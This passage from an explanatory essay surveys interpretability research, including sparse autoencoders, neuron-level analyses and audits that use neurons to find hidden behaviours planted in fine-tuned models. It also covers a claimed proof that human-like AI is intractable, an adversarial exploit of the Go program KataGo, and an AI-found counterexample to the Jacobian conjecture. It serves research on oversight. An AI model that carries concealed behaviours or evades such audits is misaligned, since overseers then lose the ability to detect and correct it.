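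If networks work like this, researchers have to recover the directions. They usually train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's activity as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" direction with such a dictionary.

The features can be informative, but they are less dependable than their labels suggest. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences and recorded which 20 features were most active. In the worst-affected layer of GPT-2, about eight of the original 20 remained after one word was swapped for a synonym, and about two remained after the whole sentence was rephrased. Gemma 2, a newer model, kept about 15 and ten. Someone who relied on these features to screen requests could therefore miss a dangerous one because of its wording. Some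 of the instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed after 21% of the single-word swaps.

Ladner and Althoff then used neural network verification to put an upper limit on how far the dictionary's version of the activity could differ from the actual activity. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word has about 10^14 versions. They enclosed all the options for each word in one region and checked the regions together, so they didn't have to test each version separately. They found substantial gaps in every layer of GPT-2, with larger ones in the later layers. Retraining one dictionary with verification in mind reduced its proven gap by about 90%.

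Interpretability methods can also find patterns where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that Google DeepMind made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

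Feature dictionaries might still help to automate compact proofs, which researchers have so far devised by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct such a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers many layers at once. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gives a meaningful guarantee for a single layer of one type but not for the whole model. The errors come largely from features that affect the same neuron. When training penalised this overlap, using only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of a layer's measured performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

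### Neurons that are cleaner than they looked

Several groups reported in 2026 that neurons are much less tangled than they had appeared. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in October, estimating in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

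Cammarata thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things first detected one idea and then came to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained the type of image network that had produced the most famous examples of such neurons, with newer design features but the same size and data. Nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

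Anthropic published similar results in November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases, which connects two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

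If these results hold up, they greatly weaken the counting argument. A model with a million neurons has too many subcircuits to examine individually, but AI agents can study and label its million neurons one at a time. Labels don't explain how the neurons work together, though, and the 2% to 4% that remain unexplained would come to 20,000 to 40,000 neurons. Cammarata also cautions that the 90% figure depends on how strongly a neuron has to fire to count and on how one job is defined.

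*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, argues that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. In one model, keeping only the most active 7.8% of certain neurons on each word or word fragment raised the prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Tracing how a larger model produces one word therefore means examining far more neurons.

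The results may also depend on which texts researchers choose, as testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe an earlier case that supports this objection, in which a neuron seemed to have a clear role in one set of sentences but responded to quite different ones in another. This is a serious problem for safety work, because a neuron's role in ordinary text may not reveal what it does in the unusual situations that worry developers.

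### Rules and exceptions

The sceptics' best argument is about compression, not the number of circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could explain a terabyte of weights, someone could presumably replace the model with a far smaller one. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the edge cases, where accidents often happen. On this view, much of a model's competence consists of exceptions that have no short description. Defenders of interpretability also recognise that they are making an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. Without it, they say, interpretability is intractable.

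Cheng (2026) tries to prove the sceptical view in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. Cheng argues that a full explanation would be a set of readable rules, like the expert systems programmers wrote in the 1980s. Those systems were much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no set of readable rules can capture what language models do. But people wrote those rules by hand, so their failure shows how little experts could put into words. A computer might extract far more rules from a trained network. Cheng also argues that rules cannot capture skills in which every variable continuously affects the others, but Newton's one-line law of gravity describes how the planets continuously affect each other's motion.

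Cheng also cites a theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. This is nearly true by definition, because an explanation that never failed would be a simpler version of the model. The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers have 8,320 parameters each, and the explanation "it returns the largest number" correctly predicts 99.92% of their answers on average. Predicting the remaining answers, about 13,000, requires a much more detailed explanation. By contrast, a network that has memorised random labels has no explanation much shorter than the list of labels.

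Language models probably fall somewhere in between. They can't rely only on memorised exceptions, because they do well on text they have never seen. But they might rely on a huge number of narrow rules that each help in only a few cases. Suppose a model uses a million rules, and the second most common applies half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Researchers who identified the top 1,000 rules could then explain about 52% of cases, but they would need about 237,000 rules to explain 90%.

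Researchers could test this by writing explanations of increasing length and using each one to predict the model's answers to new inputs, without running the model. The sceptics would be wrong about that model if the predictions became nearly perfect while the explanation was still far shorter than the most compressed copy of the model, and right if accuracy kept rising slowly until the explanation was about as long as that copy. Rare inputs would need a separate score, since they could involve many exceptions even if common ones followed simple rules. The researchers should also try the same method on a network with random weights, to check that it doesn't give high scores to explanations of noise. The three proofs about the largest of four numbers give a small example of such a comparison, but the crosscoder work shows that researchers are far from repeating it on a whole language model.

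Even if the sceptics are right about length, a long explanation can still be useful, because a safety auditor may need to find only one dangerous mechanism in it, much as a reader looks up one name in a telephone directory. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that individual neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods for steering models. The auditor could also compare each fine-tuned model with the original, neuron by neuron. If a model had acquired the behaviour in its original training, developers would have no clean copy for this comparison.

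## The claim that human-like AI is computationally out of reach

People also use large counts to argue that nobody needs to worry about advanced AI yet. If finding a program with human-like abilities would take more computation than anyone will ever have, an AI capable of taking power is a remote prospect. In a 2024 paper, Adolfi, van Rooij, who had both argued that circuits take too much work to find, and others claim to prove that finding such a program is out of reach. The idea is much older, though, and in the 1970s it helped turn much of Britain's support away from AI research.

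### Lighthill's charge

Britain's Science Research Council wanted an outsider's opinion on whether to fund AI, so it asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he described widespread disappointment with the field's first 25 years and singled out one general cause, a failure to recognise "the implications of the combinatorial explosion".

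A program with 30 options at each step must explore 30^10 paths, or about 6 x 10^14, to look ten steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two steps further in the same time. Lighthill thought this combinatorial explosion was why programs that tried to prove theorems from logical rules alone had failed. He also thought it limited programs that learned to recognise speech to tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Terry Winograd had recently written an impressive program that could converse about toy blocks, but Lighthill expected the explosion to stop anyone from extending it to a much wider range of subjects.

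Lighthill also had a better argument. Some programs avoided the explosion by using heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to search, but people had to supply them. The best chess programs, which played like good club players, scored positions with a formula that came entirely from human experience. Lighthill concluded that the intelligence was human and that the computer contributed only speed and reliability.

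The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the same volume that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years, and that finding good heuristics was part of their job. He called Lighthill's pessimism about heuristics almost an act of faith, because nobody could yet know how much they could achieve. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, made a similar reply in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that experiments had shown that chess programs usually went wrong by failing to examine a line of play, and less often by misjudging a position they had examined. Choosing what to search therefore mattered even more than the scoring formula.

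The British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Lighthill was right about some of the timing. He reported a general view that nobody would build a broad, self-organising system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and he declined to speculate beyond that. But he described handwriting recognition as completely out of reach, and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. Combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle to the methods he had seen, but he could not show that it would stop other methods.

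### A theorem about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have a proof that rules out even methods nobody has invented yet. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave and can use any learning method, present or future. Each data point pairs a situation with something a person did in it.

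In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that would be human-like in situation s. The engineer can draw samples from a distribution D and has room for a program of at most K bits. The task is to find a program A of that size such that, for a random situation from D,

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the success rate of someone who picks behaviours at random. If ten out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, for example, random picking succeeds 1% of the time, and the engineer needs a program that beats that rate by a margin of ε(n). The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The probability of finding such a program can be similarly small. Van Rooij and colleagues set this very low bar deliberately, so that proving nobody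 can reach it would be more impressive.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of samples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either a short, fast program always predicts the single bit correctly from the string, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable in general, given a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

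Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. We could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. We would repeat this several times and take the best program. If it clearly beat a coin flip, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second would almost certainly be true. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such method can exist.

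Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that look human-like only in undemanding tests. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole.

Gyges calls this a counting argument and says its core is an estimate that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. That is a little unfair, because the proof doesn't use the estimate. The number would also be a poor argument by itself, because it takes only about 900 bits to specify one of 10^270 situations, and some rules about 900-bit strings are easy to learn. For example, the right answer might depend on whether a hidden selection of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. There are 2^900 possible selections, but slightly more than 900 random examples are usually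 enough to identify the right one, and a computer can find it quickly by solving linear equations.

### Human behaviour or any behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof has a more serious problem. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a distribution that describes how people behave, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a fast program can generate samples from. The learning method has to work on all of these distributions, which is far harder than learning from people.

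A cipher shows how hard it can be to learn a short program from examples. Suppose each situation is a 128-bit string, and the right behaviour is to give the first bit of its encryption under a secret AES key. A short program that contains the key gets every answer right. But as far as anyone knows, no practical method could learn to do better than guessing from examples alone, because that would reveal a serious weakness in AES. So the theorem is right that no fast method can learn everything that a short program can do. As Guerzhoy points out, computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s. But the proof gives no reason to think that human behaviour resembles the output of a cipher.

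Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would make tasks that computers already do intractable. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so we could replace "human-like AI" with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet" and conclude that this is intractable too, although neural networks have been doing it since 2012. We could even conclude the same about telling bright images from dark ones.

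Guerzhoy attributes to the paper and to van Rooij the defence that D isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast program has to be able to generate it. But a fast program can also generate encrypted data. Another defence is that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so data about human behaviour would include some unlearnable examples, such as messages encrypted by hand. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the person's working, the task may become much easier. If the data leave out both the working and the secret key, the task may be impossible, but it isn't an interesting test of intelligence, because a person without the key couldn't do it either.

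Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem gives no lower limit on the difficulty of the engineer's real task. They say the real task must be at least as hard as their idealised version, because their idealised conditions can only make the task easier. Perfect data do make the idealised version easier, but having to cope with every distribution makes it harder. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even for a method whose inductive bias suits it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, and that question remains open.

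Existing chatbots give plausible human replies far more often than random strings of letters would. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's stronger claims, including van Rooij and colleagues' claim that today's systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns how the computation required grows as situations get longer, but it suggests that the theorem has little bearing on conversations of ordinary length.

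Even a sound version of the theorem would offer limited reassurance about safety, because an AI could be very good at finding weaknesses in software or planning a fraud without behaving like a person in most situations. Van Rooij and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They mainly argue against companies that call human-level AI inevitable and scientists who treat AI systems as models of the mind.

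Some arguments that human-like AI is impossible don't depend on counting or complexity theory. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture and that, for similar reasons, AI will never cope with open-ended environments. Guerzhoy's objection doesn't affect this argument, which is about what models can do, not how long they take to find.

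### How proteins find their shape

To build human-like AI, engineers would need to exploit structure in human behaviour, much as people and nature have exploited structure in other enormous searches. For example, a protein is a chain of amino acids that has to fold into a particular shape to function. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that it could not find that shape by trying every possible one. A chain of 100 links, each with three possible positions, would have 3^100 shapes, or about 5 x 10^47. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10^27 years, yet many small proteins fold in less than a second.

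This became known as Levinthal's paradox, although Levinthal himself concluded that proteins don't search at random. A partly correct fold usually has less energy than a loose chain, so correct pieces tend to stay in place while others form. If each link could settle into position independently, the chain would need at most 300 trials. Real links affect each other, which makes folding harder, but in 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated that even a modest energy penalty for each wrong link could reduce the folding time from longer than the age of the universe to a biologically realistic one.

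Finding a protein chain's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models. That result covers every possible chain, and most random chains probably wouldn't fold reliably. Living things mostly contain chains that fold reliably, because evolution has selected them.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, uses different structure. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids that are far apart on the chain tend to change together, they probably touch when the protein folds. The system also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories. In a blind test that year, its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was less than the width of a carbon atom.

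AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the chain folds, so its success doesn't mean computers can simulate folding in general. Its predictions are less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and some proteins have no single fixed shape to predict.

### Go without solving Go

Go is a board game with about 2 x 10^170 legal positions, far more than chess. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning.

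Suppose a player has 250 legal moves at each turn. Looking ten moves ahead means considering about 10^24 lines of play. If a network narrows each choice to three good moves, only 59,049 lines remain. If a second network evaluates the resulting positions, the program doesn't have to play each line to the end of the game. Both networks make mistakes, but searching several lines corrects many of them.

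AlphaGo learned partly from human games, so Lighthill could still have said that much of its intelligence was human. That objection is much weaker against its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero. People designed the learning method, but the program started with only the rules and learned to judge positions by playing against itself. During training, it simulated only about 1,600 continuations before each move, and it soon became much stronger than the version that had beaten Lee.

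Playing Go well is much easier than solving it, which would mean proving the outcome when both sides play perfectly. Checkers has about 5 x 10^20 positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's group began trying to solve it in 1989 and succeeded in 2007, showing that perfect play leads to a draw. Nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board.

A program that nearly always wins can still have serious blind spots. Researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to lose large groups of stones that a competent amateur would have saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 out of 15 games in 2023. KataGo's learned judgment made the search manageable but didn't guarantee good play in unusual positions.

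### A counterexample with 16 terms

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant is a polynomial that describes how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, different inputs that are close enough together always give different outputs. The conjecture was that different inputs would then give different outputs however far apart they were.

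In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a casual social media post. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that he found it using the company's Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with a proof assistant in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

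The map is also easy to check by hand. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, and its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Finding it looks much harder, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. A typical polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three has 360. For the determinant to be constant, all 1,329 of its non-constant coefficients must be zero (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently an arithmetic slip). There are far more conditions than coefficients to adjust, so Tao judged that brute force was highly unlikely to find a solution.

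The counterexample has only 16 nonzero coefficients, all whole numbers between −12 and 12. An exhaustive search of degree-seven maps with whole-number coefficients in that range would cover about 10^503 candidates.

Mathematicians have since found a simple idea behind it. We can split the polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which root goes with the linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs of factors to the same cubic. But if we change the cubic slightly, so that its roots are 1.01, 2 and 3, only one of the new pairs is close to the original pair with linear factor x − 1. Two different pairs can have the same product only if they are far apart, which is the property a counterexample needs.

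The pairs of factors must still form an ordinary three-dimensional space. With the right restrictions they do, although Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for this. The restrictions reduce a search among 10^503 maps to a choice among a few cases. However, people worked this out after they had the answer, so it doesn't show how the AI found the map. The two-variable version of the conjecture was still open when Tao wrote, and the same construction doesn't settle it.

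None of these successes shows that human-level AI is feasible, because each depended on regularities specific to its own problem. Some searches over far fewer possibilities than there are Go positions, such as finding a 128-bit AES key, remain out of reach. A Go player can tell that one position is better than another long before the game ends, but a nearly correct key looks no better than any other wrong one.
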